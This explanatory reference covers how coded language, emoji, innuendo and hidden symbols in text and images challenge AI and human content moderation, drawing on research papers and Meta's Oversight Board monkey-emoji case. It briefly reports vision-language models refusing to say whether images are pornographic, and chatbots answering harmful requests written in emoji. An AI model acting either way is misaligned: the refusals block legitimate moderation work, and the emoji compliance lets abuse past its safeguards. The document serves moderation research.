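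The model often failed when a coded expression also had a plausible literal meaning. For example, it interpreted a coded reference to child sexual abuse material as a remark about food. In another message, "djs" stood for David Jones, an Australian department store, and the model guessed that it had something to do with discounts. Some messages remained unclear to everyone, such as "Lemme google rw", where no one could work out what "rw" meant even with the full history.

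A language model may not know symbols that only a small community uses. In *ToxiTwitch* (2026), Llama-3-8B, a small open model, correctly explained 93 of 100 emotes available across Twitch, but could describe only 72 of 318 from one streamer's channel and 145 of 736 from another's. Newer models probably know more of them, but no model will have learned emotes that channels add after the model's training ends.

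A glossary should help most in cases like these, where the model lacks a fact that regular members of the channel could supply in a sentence. Someone would have to keep it up to date, and an entry based on a rumour would mislead the model. The guide that Firoozfar and colleagues tested explains how people create codes, not what particular codes mean, so their results aren't direct evidence that glossaries work.

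### Who is speaking, and to whom

Sometimes the missing information is who wrote the message. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) built the collection of slurs that Chance and Chang later used. They asked annotators whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the targeted group, and whether they would if the author didn't. The annotators' answers differed for some posts. Many hate speech datasets don't include enough information about the speaker, the audience or their relationship to make this distinction.

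However, knowing the speaker's group doesn't produce a single right answer. Agreement among annotators from the same community ranged from only 0.06 to 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only six to nine people annotated each slur, so their answers don't represent what a whole community thinks.

An emoji's meaning can also depend on who receives it. According to *People's Views on Smiley Emoji on WeChat Platform, Positive Emotion and Sarcasm* (2026), younger users of WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, are more likely to take a smiley emoji from an older person to mean the opposite.

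Information about the speaker can also bias a model. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) added phrases such as "The Indian person said" to 3,000 English sentences that people had labelled as hateful or not. The phrases covered five groups: British, Indian, Singaporean, Jamaican and African-American. GPT-4 Turbo changed its judgement on about 2% of the sentences, and Llama-3-8B on 12% to 24%, depending on the group.

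The researchers also rewrote the sentences in an imitation of each group's dialect, without naming the group. GPT-4 Turbo then changed its judgement on between 8% and 11% of the sentences. Llama-3-8B judged one harmless sentence, about putting something back after a procedure, to be hateful once it was rewritten in imitation African-American dialect.

The dialect results are less reliable than the others. Llama-3-8B wrote the dialect imitations, and some read like caricatures, so the models' judgements may have changed partly because the writing was odd. In about 2.5% of cases it returned a refusal or nonsense instead, which could also have changed the judgement. The paper contradicts itself on whether hateful or harmless sentences changed more often, so it is poor evidence about the direction of any bias. All four models are now old, and the larger ones gave much steadier judgements when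 the researchers stated the speaker's ethnicity.

A platform therefore can't assume that more information about the speaker will make decisions fairer. It could run each test message with several speakers and check whether the decision changes only where the policy justifies the change. A note that the author belongs to the group a slur targets might justify a different decision, but the author's ethnicity shouldn't affect the decision on a sentence about lunch.

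### Recognising a meaning and acting on it

Recognising a code does not establish that anyone did something wrong. Firoozfar and colleagues point out that vulnerable people use coded language to discuss sensitive subjects safely, while others use it to hide abuse. They suggest using code detection as an early screening step and having separate models or human reviewers judge intent, target and harm. OpenAI likewise lets developers decide what to do with its model's conclusions, and Meta uses language models to give a second opinion on some posts.

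*When Smiley Turns Hostile* reports that chatbots sometimes understand a harmful request written in emoji and still answer it.

Two models given the same policy and the same post may reach different decisions. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4 often labelled a post "rude" when Qwen 3.5, another open model, labelled it acceptable. Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to cite the exceptions. Two of the researchers reviewed these cases and agreed on which model had made the better decision only 40% of the time.

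## Innuendo and coded symbols in images

A picture can suggest something sexual or hateful even when every object in it is harmless, because the meaning may come from how the objects are arranged, a caption or something the viewer already knows. A classifier trained to detect naked bodies and weapons finds neither in such a picture, so it gives the picture a low risk score.

### Two hands and a caption

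*From Recognition to Reasoning* (Gu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a meme that pairs a close-up of two hands with a Chinese caption meaning "How to correctly grab a man's heart". The paper's expert annotators judged that the ambiguous grip and the caption together hint at a sexual organ or act. Neither does so alone, since the caption could be the title of a dating column and the hands could belong to any couple.

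An object detector draws boxes around the things it recognises and names them, so it would report two hands and their positions. It has no label for a suggestive grip. A nudity classifier would find no exposed body parts except hands, and might score the picture 0.02. If other software read the caption and passed it to a text classifier, the caption might score 0.03. (Both scores are invented.)

Combining the two scores doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a wedding photo of a couple holding hands, posted with the same caption, also scores 0.02 for the picture and 0.03 for the text. Whether the platform adds the scores, multiplies them or takes the higher one, both posts get the same result. To tell them apart, a model has to process the picture and the words together.

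A vision-language model does this, but it can still get the meaning wrong. Gu and colleagues' model, MemeGuard, described the picture as two hands clasped in affection. It then inferred that a light-hearted message about an emotional bond had no sexual implications, and labelled the meme harmless. The error began in the first step, which took the grip literally, and the later steps built on it.

The annotators called the meme harmful because, under their rules, any clear sexual suggestion is vulgar and anything vulgar is harmful. They also noted that the sender can use the literal meaning to deny the sexual one, as with a fruit emoji.

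### How MemeGuard learned to judge memes

MemeGuard was trained on MemeMind, a collection of 43,223 English and Chinese memes that Gu and colleagues assembled from five public datasets. Their definition of "vulgar" explicitly covers innuendo, including puns and objects or gestures that stand for sexual acts, as well as nudity and crude language. The other four categories are discrimination, offensive content, violence and antagonism (deliberately stirring up conflict).

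GPT-4o drafted a label and an explanation for each meme, and Qwen3-VL-Plus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the drafts. The models' answers were consistent for 88.6% of the memes. Human experts annotated the other 11.4% from scratch. They also reviewed the consistent group and found an error rate of 16%, so a platform that relied on agreement between models instead of human review would have missed those errors.

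Five trained annotators also labelled 1,000 randomly chosen memes. Their agreement was 0.81 out of 1, far higher than among the community members who judged slurs for Chance and colleagues. The meme annotators all followed one detailed set of rules, so ordinary users would probably agree less.

Gu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model, and trained it in three stages:

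1. The model learned to write captions that explain a meme, including its wordplay and cultural background.
2. It learned to work through the five harm categories as the annotated explanations do, and to give a final label.
3. It produced eight answers for each meme, and the training process rewarded answers that had a caption close to the experts', the right categories and the right verdict.

The table compares the result with those of other systems on the memes that Gu and colleagues set aside for testing. CLIP is an older model trained to match images with text.

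| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text only | 76% | 57% | 0.65 |
| CLIP, image only | 79% | 72% | 0.75 |
| CLIP, image and text | 81% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 92% | 51% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 57% | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ordinary training on MemeMind | 80% | 83% | 0.82 |
| MemeGuard | 84% | 88% | 0.86 |

The small Qwen model scored 0.71 before any training on MemeMind, so ordinary training accounts for most of the improvement and the three-stage method for the rest. GPT-5.5 was not trained on MemeMind, and some of its misses may be memes that count as harmful only under MemeMind's broad rules.

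The CLIP rows suggest that most of these memes don't depend much on combining the picture with the words. Using the text and image together scored only 0.01 higher than using the image alone, perhaps partly because the caption is usually printed on the image. Either way, a system could do well on MemeMind overall and still miss most memes like the one with the hands.

Gu and colleagues report that, in a sample of 400 test memes, MemeGuard's explanations were right about the vulgar category 94% of the time, compared with 61% for the untrained Qwen model. This is encouraging, but the category also includes nudity and swearing, which are much easier to detect than innuendo.

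MemeGuard's training carries over at least partly to other memes. On PrideMM, a separate set of memes about LGBTQ+ people, MemeGuard was right 77% of the time without training on any of them. The untrained Qwen model scored 63%, and the best system trained on PrideMM scored 78%.

MemeGuard catches more harmful memes than GPT-5.5 but also wrongly flags more harmless ones. Going by its precision and recall, it wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless memes, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.5. In a feed of 1,000 memes of which 40 were harmful, MemeGuard would catch 35 and wrongly flag about 121, while GPT-5.5 would catch 23 and wrongly flag about 63.

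One of MemeGuard's false positives shows a woman with a black eye and the words "A man who has to mark his territory is a coward". MemeGuard correctly described the picture and identified the text as criticism of abuse, but still labelled the meme harmful, partly on the grounds that it normalised violence. This error came from applying the rules badly, unlike the one with the hands, where MemeGuard misread the picture.

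### Words that people see and models miss

Sometimes the model fails earlier, because it doesn't perceive the harmful element at all. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, tested this with CamHarmTI, a set of more than 4,500 posts in which a picture conceals one word of a harmful sentence. In one picture, a family sits on a beach, and the people and their picnic mats form the word "die". With the accompanying text, the post encourages suicide.

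The posts conceal words in three ways. The table shows how often people and models could read them.

| How the picture forms the word | People | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Same Qwen model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of people and scenery | 96% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 89% |
| Objects such as shells, laid out as letters | 97% | 91% | 70% | 98% |
| Slightly darker areas of the picture | 98% | 7% | 5% | 76% |

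GPT-4o and the Qwen model read every word when it was shown in black text on a white background. The paper's abstract gives 2.1% as GPT-4o's score for the first kind of picture, but the detailed results list that as LLaVA-1.5-7B's score. The 2.1% was the best score of the 12 models.

The figures for people come from only four participants, whom the researchers had told to look for hidden words. Another 114 people judged whether posts were harmful without that hint. For words formed by scenery, they were right about 64% to 71% of the time, with the higher figure on phones. These numbers are rough because each person saw only six posts, two of each kind. A fair number of ordinary viewers would apparently miss the word too, though far less often than a moderation system would, judging by the models' scores.

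Larger models in the same family did no better. They had more capacity for language but much the same component for processing images. Shrinking the picture helped because it removes fine detail and leaves the overall shapes. Adding three worked examples to the instructions made almost no difference.

Li and colleagues trained only the part of the Qwen model that processes images, using 500 posts of each kind. After training, the model could read the hidden words and recognised that 88% of the posts in which scenery formed words were harmful, up from 31%. Its performance on a general test of image understanding barely changed.

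All the posts in CamHarmTI are harmful, so these scores don't show whether the trained model would also detect threats in ordinary beach photos. The test covers hate, violence, harassment, extremism and self-harm, but not sexual content. It is most relevant to coded images in which someone has deliberately hidden a word, and an innuendo like the one with the hands contains no hidden word.

### Combining symbols and recognising references

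A model that recognises every symbol in a picture may still fail to combine them. In *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) gave models pictures of emoji sequences that stood for words or phrases. One sequence showed a smiling face, a light bulb and a prohibition sign. The intended answer was "Not the brightest bulb", but the model answered "bright idea", a familiar phrase that fit the face and the bulb but left out the prohibition sign, which reversed the meaning.

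The same mistake could affect moderation. A knife followed by a prohibition sign may be part of a campaign against knife crime, but a model that ignores the prohibition sign could classify the message as a threat.

GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.56 on English words and 0.35 on English idioms. It got 3.3% of four-character Chinese idioms exactly right. Many of the Chinese puzzles depend on sound, as when a picture of a bucket (*tǒng*) stands for "same" (*tóng*). Models often recovered individual characters of an idiom but not the whole phrase. The sequences are deliberately difficult puzzles, so a model would presumably do better with a widely used combination.

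Other pictures depend on a cultural reference. Kommers, Mihai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* using the card game Dixit. A player gives a clue to a surreal picture and scores only if some, but not all, of the other players pick the right card. Like innuendo, a good clue is a hint that only part of the audience will understand.

For a card showing a woman in a long blue cloak, one person gave the clue "Let it go", after the song from the film *Frozen*. The small model GLM-4.6V-Flash wrote "A woman in a long blue cloak". Five annotators who didn't know who had written each clue rated 78 human clues and 72 from two other models on a scale from 1 (no cultural knowledge needed) to 3 (specialist knowledge needed). The human clues averaged 1.82 and the models' clues 1.15. A larger comparison found the same lack of cultural references in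 all six models tested.

This experiment measured how models write hints, but a moderator needs to interpret them. A model may understand hints that it would never write. The ratings of the clues suggest this too, since two Gemini models that helped to rate them picked the intended card for 62% and 65% of the clues, compared with 57% for the human annotators. However, models wrote nearly half of those clues, and their clues tended to be more literal. The people who wrote the human clues had also chosen their own cards, often with a clue already in mind, so the comparison between human and model clues exaggerates the models' lack of imagination.

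Even a model that recognises a dangerous detail may not act on it. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), three vision-language models correctly answered a question about the hazard for between 48 and 51 of 60 pairs of images, but gave the right safety verdict on both images for only 15 to 28 pairs. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model called an unsafe image safe, it could still answer the question about the hazard, so better recognition alone wouldn't have corrected most of those errors.

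### Moderation services when nobody is naked

Commercial services are good at recognising open pornography. *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested services from Amazon, Microsoft, Sightengine and Imagga on 1,000 pornographic and 1,000 neutral images. The services classified between 83% and 95% of the images correctly.

Three of the services did much worse on 300 video frames of school bullying, where the viewer has to work out what people are doing to each other. Sightengine flagged 41% of the frames, Amazon 27% and Microsoft 6%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers' rule banned even mild physical conflict between pupils, while the services look for more general kinds of violence.

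In Bao and colleagues' system, a vision-language model lists the objects in a picture, describes what is happening, and then looks for metaphors and symbols. A language model checks the descriptions against a written rule. With GPT-4o as its vision-language model, the system flagged 95% of the bullying frames. Every frame showed bullying, so that result doesn't measure whether looking for hidden meanings also produces false alarms.

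Bao and colleagues also found that a vision-language model may refuse to say whether a picture is pornographic, because its developer has trained it to avoid the subject. Their system asks the model ten times and uses a second model to discard the refusals.

*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to a test of suggestive pictures without nudity. It uses 287 sets of images that are each acceptable alone but harmful together, along with 287 harmless sets. One harmful set shows scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down, which together suggest suicide by overdose.

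| System | Harmful sets caught | Harmless sets passed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 10% | 95% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 16% | 97% |
| Baidu | 22% | 97% |
| Tencent | 30% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 67% |
| MiShield | 92% | 90% |

The first four are commercial moderation services, and MiShield is a small model that Lv and colleagues trained for this task. The services accept only one image at a time, so the researchers joined each set into a single picture for them. This made the task harder. GPT-5.4's detection rate fell from 76% to 59% on the joined pictures, which was still about twice the best service's rate.

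The general models also had an advantage, because Lv and colleagues used the same three models to label the data. They accepted a label automatically whenever all three models agreed, so on those items the models were scored against their own earlier answers. Human annotators settled the cases where the models disagreed.

Sexual content made up 120 of the 1,434 harmful sets in the collection. No image in those sets shows nudity, since each one had to be acceptable on its own. The published scores for the commercial services combine all seven types of harm, so the 16% for OpenAI's service covers more than sexual innuendo. MiShield was weaker on sexual content than on drugs or violence. The researchers say this is because a weapon is a concrete object, while suggestive details also appear in ordinary fashion and social photos.

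Moderation services can also miss hateful images. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), researchers collected 30 hateful images of people to remake with non-human characters. Two moderation services caught none of the originals. A service that scores only nudity and violence would get this result however well it worked, so a buyer needs to check which harms a service covers for images before relying on it.

### Hate symbols and hand signs

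Known symbols should be easier to detect than innuendo because they have definite shapes, but the same symbol can have several uses. The policy in *SafeVision* (2025), which describes an image moderation model, lists the swastika, the Celtic cross and the skull and crossbones as examples of hateful symbols. Hindus, Buddhists and Jains use the swastika as a religious symbol, Celtic crosses stand in many Irish graveyards, and a skull and crossbones may be a poison warning or part of a child's pirate costume. A model that applied the list literally would flag these harmless uses too.

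A symbol's surroundings often show what it means, as when a swastika appears on a temple gate rather than an armband. Words, however, can mislead a model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how vision-language models explain their decisions about hateful memes, found that the models overreacted to certain keywords, missed coded hate, and gave faulty reasoning for some correct decisions.

Hand signs are harder because their meanings vary by country, and a photo may not show where the sender or the audience lives. In *Mind the Gesture* (2025), Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues asked 268 people from 51 countries about the meanings of 25 gestures. Crossed fingers mean good luck in the United States but can be obscene in Vietnam. The "OK" sign can be a homophobic insult in Turkey.

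The researchers combined gestures and countries into 288 pairs, each rated by about five annotators. They counted a pair as offensive if at least three annotators found it rude or worse, or if at least one called it hateful. GPT-4o flagged 87% of the offensive pairs, but it also wrongly flagged 58% of the others.

The models were also better at recognising offence in the United States than elsewhere. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision was right 65% of the time for the US and 48% for other countries. A platform that set one threshold worldwide could therefore flag a harmless greeting in one country and miss an insult in another. The test instructions named the country, so a moderator that receives only a photo has an even harder task.

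### Whose pictures look suggestive

Nudity classifiers often have a category for pictures that are "suggestive" or "sexy" without being explicit. Scores for this category are the obvious tool for finding innuendo, but they depend heavily on what the people who labelled the training pictures considered sexual. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) points out that what counts as "not safe for work" (NSFW) varies between cultures, and that classifiers may flag some kinds of bodies more than others.

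There is evidence from several sources that classifiers score images of women and men differently. *Large image datasets* (2020) reports a classifier's NSFW scores for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories that developers have used to train many image models. The categories with the highest average scores mostly showed young women. This doesn't prove the classifier was biased, because some of the pictures were explicit. The "kimono" category, for example, included an erotic photograph with exposed genitals.

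A test on art gives clearer evidence because every flag counted as a mistake. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on artistic nudes from the WikiArt collection. Two flagged works showing women significantly more often than works showing men, and all three flagged the same 81 works. In a comparison of censored and uncensored artworks, the censored ones were no more explicit but tended to place the body near the centre with fewer other things around it. The classifiers seem to have responded partly to composition, which has little to do with whether a picture is pornographic.

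Health education pictures raise a similar problem. A photo that teaches women to check their breasts for lumps has to show a breast, and cropping it to make the instructions clearer also puts the body in the centre. A caption can explain the purpose, but a classifier that scores only pixels doesn't receive the caption.

This bias can also distort research. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used an NSFW detector to study how image generators portray women and men. It acknowledged earlier evidence from Mauro and Schellmann that such detectors tend to flag more images of women as suggestive. If a detector scores women higher than men for the same pose and clothing, it will make a generator look more biased than it is.

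An overall error rate can hide the difference. Suppose a platform tests a classifier on 1,000 harmless beach photos, half of women and half of men, and it wrongly flags 60 of the women and 20 of the men. The overall false positive rate is 8%, but women receive three-quarters of the false flags. If the platform lowers the threshold to catch more innuendo, the classifier will flag more harmless photos, probably more of women than of men. It would still miss the meme with the two hands, because the "suggestive" score is based on bodies and clothing, and the meme shows almost nothing of either.

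## Errors on live platforms in both directions

On a live platform, whether a post stays up depends on a classifier's score, but also on whether users report it, whether software sends the report to a human reviewer, and whether that reviewer speaks the language. The Oversight Board's decision *Emojis Targeting Black People* (10 February 2026) gives a detailed public account of this process for two posts that used monkey emoji to refer to Black people. Meta set up the Board to review its moderation decisions, and the Board can overrule the company on individual posts. Meta's software and human reviewers had left both posts up.

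### Two posts with monkey emoji

In May 2025 a Facebook user in Brazil posted a scene from the film *The Hangover*, dubbed into Portuguese, in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the video labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and mentioned boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was a single monkey emoji.

The other post was an Instagram comment, also from May 2025. A user in Ireland had made a video condemning a group of teenagers who shouted a racist slur at a Black woman in the street. Someone replied that they wanted the situation to "blow up" and looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street with all the monkeys, using a monkey emoji to refer to Black people.

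The emoji in the Irish comment replaces a group's name, a kind of substitution that Perspective mostly missed in HatemojiCheck. The Brazilian video is harder to interpret because a viewer has to know that the two clubs recruit young Brazilian players, that many of these players are Black, and that rival fans have compared some of them to monkeys.

| Stage | Brazilian video | Irish comment |
|---|---|---|
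| Classifier | Picked it out as a possible violation, then judged it harmless | Picked it out as a possible violation, but couldn't identify the language and took no action |
| User reports | 12 people reported it, but Meta didn't prioritise it for human review | 62 people reported it, with the same result |
| Appeal to Meta | Human reviewers left it up | Human reviewers left it up |
| Appeal to the Board | Meta looked again and removed it in July 2025 | Meta looked again and removed it in July 2025 |
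| Board's ruling, February 2026 | Overturned Meta's original decision | Overturned Meta's original decision |

The software couldn't identify the language, which was English, and the system stopped before reaching a decision. This miss is therefore poor evidence about whether the classifier could interpret a monkey emoji. The Brazilian miss is better evidence because the classifier reached a decision and got it wrong.

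Meta removed the posts about two months after they appeared, and only after the Board had chosen the cases. By then the Brazilian video had more than 22,000 views. It is unclear how many people saw the Irish comment, because the decision lists just over 4,000 views for the video above it in one place and more than 293,000 likes in another.

### Why the reviewers left them up

Meta told the Oversight Board that the context was ambiguous and that reviewers hadn't examined everything in the posts and had misapplied the guidance on visual signs such as emoji. A software fault also prevented Meta's system from translating the Brazilian post properly and sending it to the right queue, so the first person to assess it didn't know Portuguese. The decision doesn't explain how this fits with its statement that the reported posts weren't prioritised for human review. Meta said it had since fixed the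 fault and coached the reviewers.

A reviewer who can't read Portuguese would see a comedy clip about a monkey with a monkey emoji underneath, which looks like a sensible caption. The club names might make the reviewer wonder, but the line about Brazilian boys is what connects the monkey to people. Better training on emoji wouldn't have helped this reviewer much.

Ambiguity is a weaker excuse for the Irish comment, which makes no sense if the emoji refer to actual monkeys. Meta's published policy gives comparisons between Black people and apes as an example of dehumanising speech, and its internal guidance lists the monkey and banana emoji as possible ways of making such a comparison. The anti-vaccine groups that wrote "cake" for a vaccine relied on moderators not knowing the code, but Meta already knew this one and still missed it twice on appeal.

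### How Meta decides what to remove

Meta doesn't treat any emoji as a violation in itself. It told the Oversight Board that emoji meanings vary between users and regions, so reviewers should consider the picture, the caption, any text on the video, the main post and the related comments. Meta also said its automated systems analyse the whole post, including its metadata and earlier patterns of violations.

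But Meta added that its hateful conduct classifiers prioritize explicit violations to reduce the risk of wrongful removals. Coded emoji are rarely explicit, so a classifier with these priorities will leave some coded abuse up even when it works as Meta intends.

Until 7 January 2025, Meta's software looked for hateful conduct and removed what it found. Its systems can still detect possible violations, but Meta told the Board that removals now depend on reports from users or from outside organisations it calls Trusted Partners. It may still remove posts without waiting for a report in countries in crisis, or to deal with a particular high-risk trend.

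Relying on user reports helps with emoji because hardly anyone will report a zoo for captioning a video with a monkey emoji. It works badly when a coded post circulates only among people who enjoy it. In the Board's case, a total of 74 people reported the two posts, but the system failed at the next stage.

Meta's other statements are hard to reconcile with this account. Meta's *Protecting Players and Fans during FIFA World Cup 2026™* (2026) reports that the company removed 2.6 million pieces of hateful content from Facebook and Instagram in the last three months of 2025, and found more than 74% of it before anyone reported it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* calls this measure the proactive rate and defines it as the share of violating content that Meta found and acted on before a report. If removals depended on reports, this rate should be low. The exceptions for crises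 and high-risk trends may cover a lot of content, or the description Meta gave the Board may have been too simple.

The 74% is a share of what Meta removed and leaves out everything it missed, so it doesn't measure recall either. Suppose a platform has 10,000 hateful posts and removes 1,000 of them, 740 on its own initiative and 260 after reports. Its proactive rate is 74%, but its recall is 10%.

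### A second opinion in the wrong place for missed posts

Meta told the Oversight Board that since January 2025 it had been using large language models more widely to give a second opinion on enforcement decisions. The models mainly review content that another system has already flagged for removal. This check can correct a wrongful decision to remove a post, but it can't catch a harmful post that was never flagged.

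Using a language model to recheck only the posts that a classifier flags can raise precision but not recall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts with a monkey emoji are hateful, and a cautious classifier flags 50 posts, of which 40 are hateful. If the language model rechecks those 50 without making mistakes, it clears the 10 innocent posts and precision rises from 80% to 100%. Recall stays at 40% because the model never receives the other 60 hateful posts. If it also wrongly clears five hateful posts, recall drops to 35%.

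No language model reviewed either of the Board's two posts. Meta could have used one to recheck posts that its classifier clears but several people report. Both posts would have qualified, and rechecking only such posts would take far less work than rechecking everything on Facebook. It is unclear whether the model would have understood the two posts, particularly the Brazilian one.

Meta has since described a larger role for these models. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) announces a gradual move to more advanced systems that, according to the company, can understand regional code words, slang and emoji meanings. Meta says these systems will take over only where they have consistently outperformed its existing methods in testing. Its published example of success with nuance is a fake sporting goods shop that used a real company's logo, which shows little about how the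 systems interpret emoji such as the monkey or the peach.

There is some evidence that language models now also find content that other systems missed. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026, Meta says that using them to close "enforcement gaps" reduced the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, a drop of roughly a quarter or more. However, nudity is usually much easier to recognise than a coded insult.

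### What people mean by the monkey

To find out how people ordinarily use the monkey emoji, the Oversight Board searched Meta's library of public content. It looked at the 150 posts with the most engagement on Facebook and Instagram between October 2024 and October 2025. Most used the emoji with videos of monkeys, memes or light-hearted pranks.

Some posts about Black people used the emoji to compare them to animals. Others used it to draw attention to racism that someone had suffered, and some users who appeared to be Black used it about themselves or as a joke, though the Board couldn't verify who they were. Many of the football posts were dehumanising, often towards particular players, while a smaller number discussed or condemned the abuse.

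A rule that removed every post with a monkey emoji would therefore remove complaints about racism and many monkey videos. The Board didn't publish counts for these uses, so its search doesn't give a base rate. The search also covered the most popular posts, which are an unusual sample. A funny animal video can get millions of views, while a lone monkey emoji in the comments under a footballer's holiday photo, which is closer to how players receive abuse, may get almost none.

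The usual figure for how much football abuse takes the form of emoji comes from a 2020 study by the Professional Footballers' Association, the players' union in England and Wales, and the data company Signify. According to the Board, the study found more than 3,000 explicitly abusive tweets sent to players. Of these, 56% were racist, and emoji made up 29% of the racist tweets, or roughly 490.

The 29% is the share of known racist tweets that used emoji, not the share of emoji tweets that were racist. The study counted explicitly abusive tweets, so it may have missed more heavily coded ones. The figure is six years old and covers one platform, but it shows that a filter limited to written slurs would have missed a sizeable part of the abuse.

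These attacks have followed penalty shootouts in major football finals. Media Diversity Institute's *One Missed Penalty Away from Hate* reports that three Black England players, Marcus Rashford, Jadon Sancho and Bukayo Saka, missed penalties in the Euro 2020 final, and within seconds people began posting racist slurs and monkey emoji on their accounts. One man later pleaded guilty to posting a monkey emoji on Sancho's Instagram page. *French players racially abused for missing penalties, Meta reacts* (Mwila, 2022) reports that Instagram users sent monkey and banana emoji to Kingsley Coman, Aurélien Tchouaméni and Randal Kolo Muani after France lost the 2022 World Cup final on penalties.

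A monkey emoji under a Black player's latest photo, ten minutes after a missed penalty, is far more likely to be abuse than the same emoji under a wildlife video. Platforms already have the account, the time and the match result, and can use them without a model that is better at interpreting the emoji itself. Some of the comments will still be from fans quoting the abuse to condemn it.

### Meta's response

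The Oversight Board recommended that Meta audit the training data for its hateful conduct systems and keep updating it with new uses of emoji in all languages. It also asked the company to coordinate its rules against hate campaigns, and to monitor emoji abuse before, during and immediately after major sporting events. Meta replied on its page *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), which it updated in April 2026. It labelled the recommendations on training data and sporting events "implementing in full" and the one on hate campaigns "work Meta already does".

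The label on the first recommendation overstates Meta's response. The Board said it would count the audit as done when Meta supplied detailed results and the improvements it would make. Meta said that it generally updates the training data every day and would "consider how to share relevant insights" in a confidential update, which doesn't commit it to supplying audit results.

Daily updates don't guarantee that the data cover new codes. According to Meta, the data incorporate content from user reports and will also include content on which its more advanced AI has acted. A coded use that users don't report and the AI doesn't act on could therefore be missing. Meta also says it continuously monitors its classifiers' precision. That would reveal wrongful removals, but not harmful posts that the classifiers missed, such as the two monkey posts. To find more of these, Meta would have to sample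 posts that its systems had let through and have people who know the local slang review them.

Board member Julie Owono (2026) argues in *Meta Action on Emoji-Based Racism is Welcome as World Cup Begins* that Meta's answer to the second recommendation falls short. Meta has separate rules for harassment of individuals and attacks on groups. Owono is concerned about people who are clearly the targets of a campaign even though the posts don't name them. The Brazilian video, for example, named two clubs but no players. Meta says its existing policies already cover both direct and indirect targeting.

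### The 2026 World Cup

The World Cup that began on 11 June 2026 was the first major test of these promises. Meta had said it would set up working groups for the tournament and, where necessary, look for hateful content before users reported it. Players could also protect their own accounts with Hidden Words, an Instagram setting that, according to Meta, filters comments and message requests containing offensive words, phrases or emoji and lets users add their own terms. Before the tournament, Meta announced a similar setting for athletes and teams on Facebook.

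A player who adds the monkey emoji to that list creates a blanket rule that hides comments only on their own account, and much of the downside falls on that player. A fan's harmless monkey joke would be hidden there, but the fan could still post it elsewhere. The setting doesn't remove abuse that people post on their own pages, so it would not have affected the Brazilian video.

Abuse continued throughout the tournament. Human Rights Watch's *FIFA Should Tackle Racism and Discrimination On and Off the Pitch* (2026) describes racist posts after the Dutch and German teams went out. The international players' union complains of "a growing pattern of abuse", online and in person, in the Associated Press' *FIFPro union says players at World Cup need more protection* (2026).

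FIFA, football's world governing body, runs its own monitoring service across the major social media platforms. FIFA (2026) reported on 1 July that the service had scanned more than 6 million posts and comments during the group stage. Its software sent 225,000 to human reviewers, who confirmed that about 89,000 were abusive. The software's precision was therefore about 40%, which is acceptable when a person checks every flag but would be too low for removing posts automatically.

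At the same stage in 2022, the service had identified 6,700 abusive comments. FIFA says it scanned 33% more posts this time, so the share it found abusive rose about tenfold, from roughly 0.15% to 1.5%. Abuse by football fans probably didn't become ten times more common in four years. FIFA points to better detection and the larger tournament, with 48 teams instead of 32, although it also sees a worrying trend in racist abuse.

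FIFA (2026) reported that by the eve of the final, its staff had reviewed more than half a million messages the software had flagged and had reported over 200,000 abusive or threatening posts and comments. A Reuters report in October, carried by Ammon News as *More than half of monitored players and officials received abusive messages* (2026), gave the final figures. Of the 1,606 players, coaches and officials the service protected, 812 had received at least one abusive message. Human reviewers had confirmed about 240,000 abusive posts out of 17.1 million, and 12% of the abuse was racist. One person received more than 10,000 abusive posts, 40% of them racist.

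A separate tool scanned 60.7 million comments on the official channels of FIFA and its member associations and hid 9.2 million (about 15%), including spam. Mistakes matter more with this tool than in the first process, because a wrong flag can hide a supporter's comment instead of just taking up a reviewer's time.

None of these totals shows how much of the abuse used emoji, or how much of it Meta's systems caught before FIFA did. Meta promised the Board an update on its World Cup measures. The useful figures would be how many hateful emoji comments Meta removed, how long they were visible before removal, and how many it found in a random sample of comments it had left up.

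### When platforms block too much

In 2015, Instagram excluded the eggplant from its emoji search, an early example of the opposite error, hiding harmless posts. The company told BuzzFeed News that people consistently used the emoji for content that broke the rules. People could still post the eggplant, but the block hid photos of roasted eggplant from the search along with sexual pictures. Instagram didn't publish how many of each it had hidden.

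Meta's later rule on sexual solicitation is narrower. Its published standards list emoji commonly used in a sexual way as one kind of suggestive element, which matters when a post also offers or asks for sex or nude pictures. When news outlets noticed the wording in 2019, some wrongly reported that Facebook and Instagram had banned the eggplant and the peach. Under this rule, the peach message from the start of this reference would be a sexual remark but not a request.

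Applying the rule means recognising an indirect request, which is harder than recognising an eggplant emoji. Meta reports that in early tests, its newer AI systems caught more than twice as much violating sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. But Meta doesn't give the starting figures or say how many test posts relied on emoji, so the result doesn't show how well the systems interpret them.

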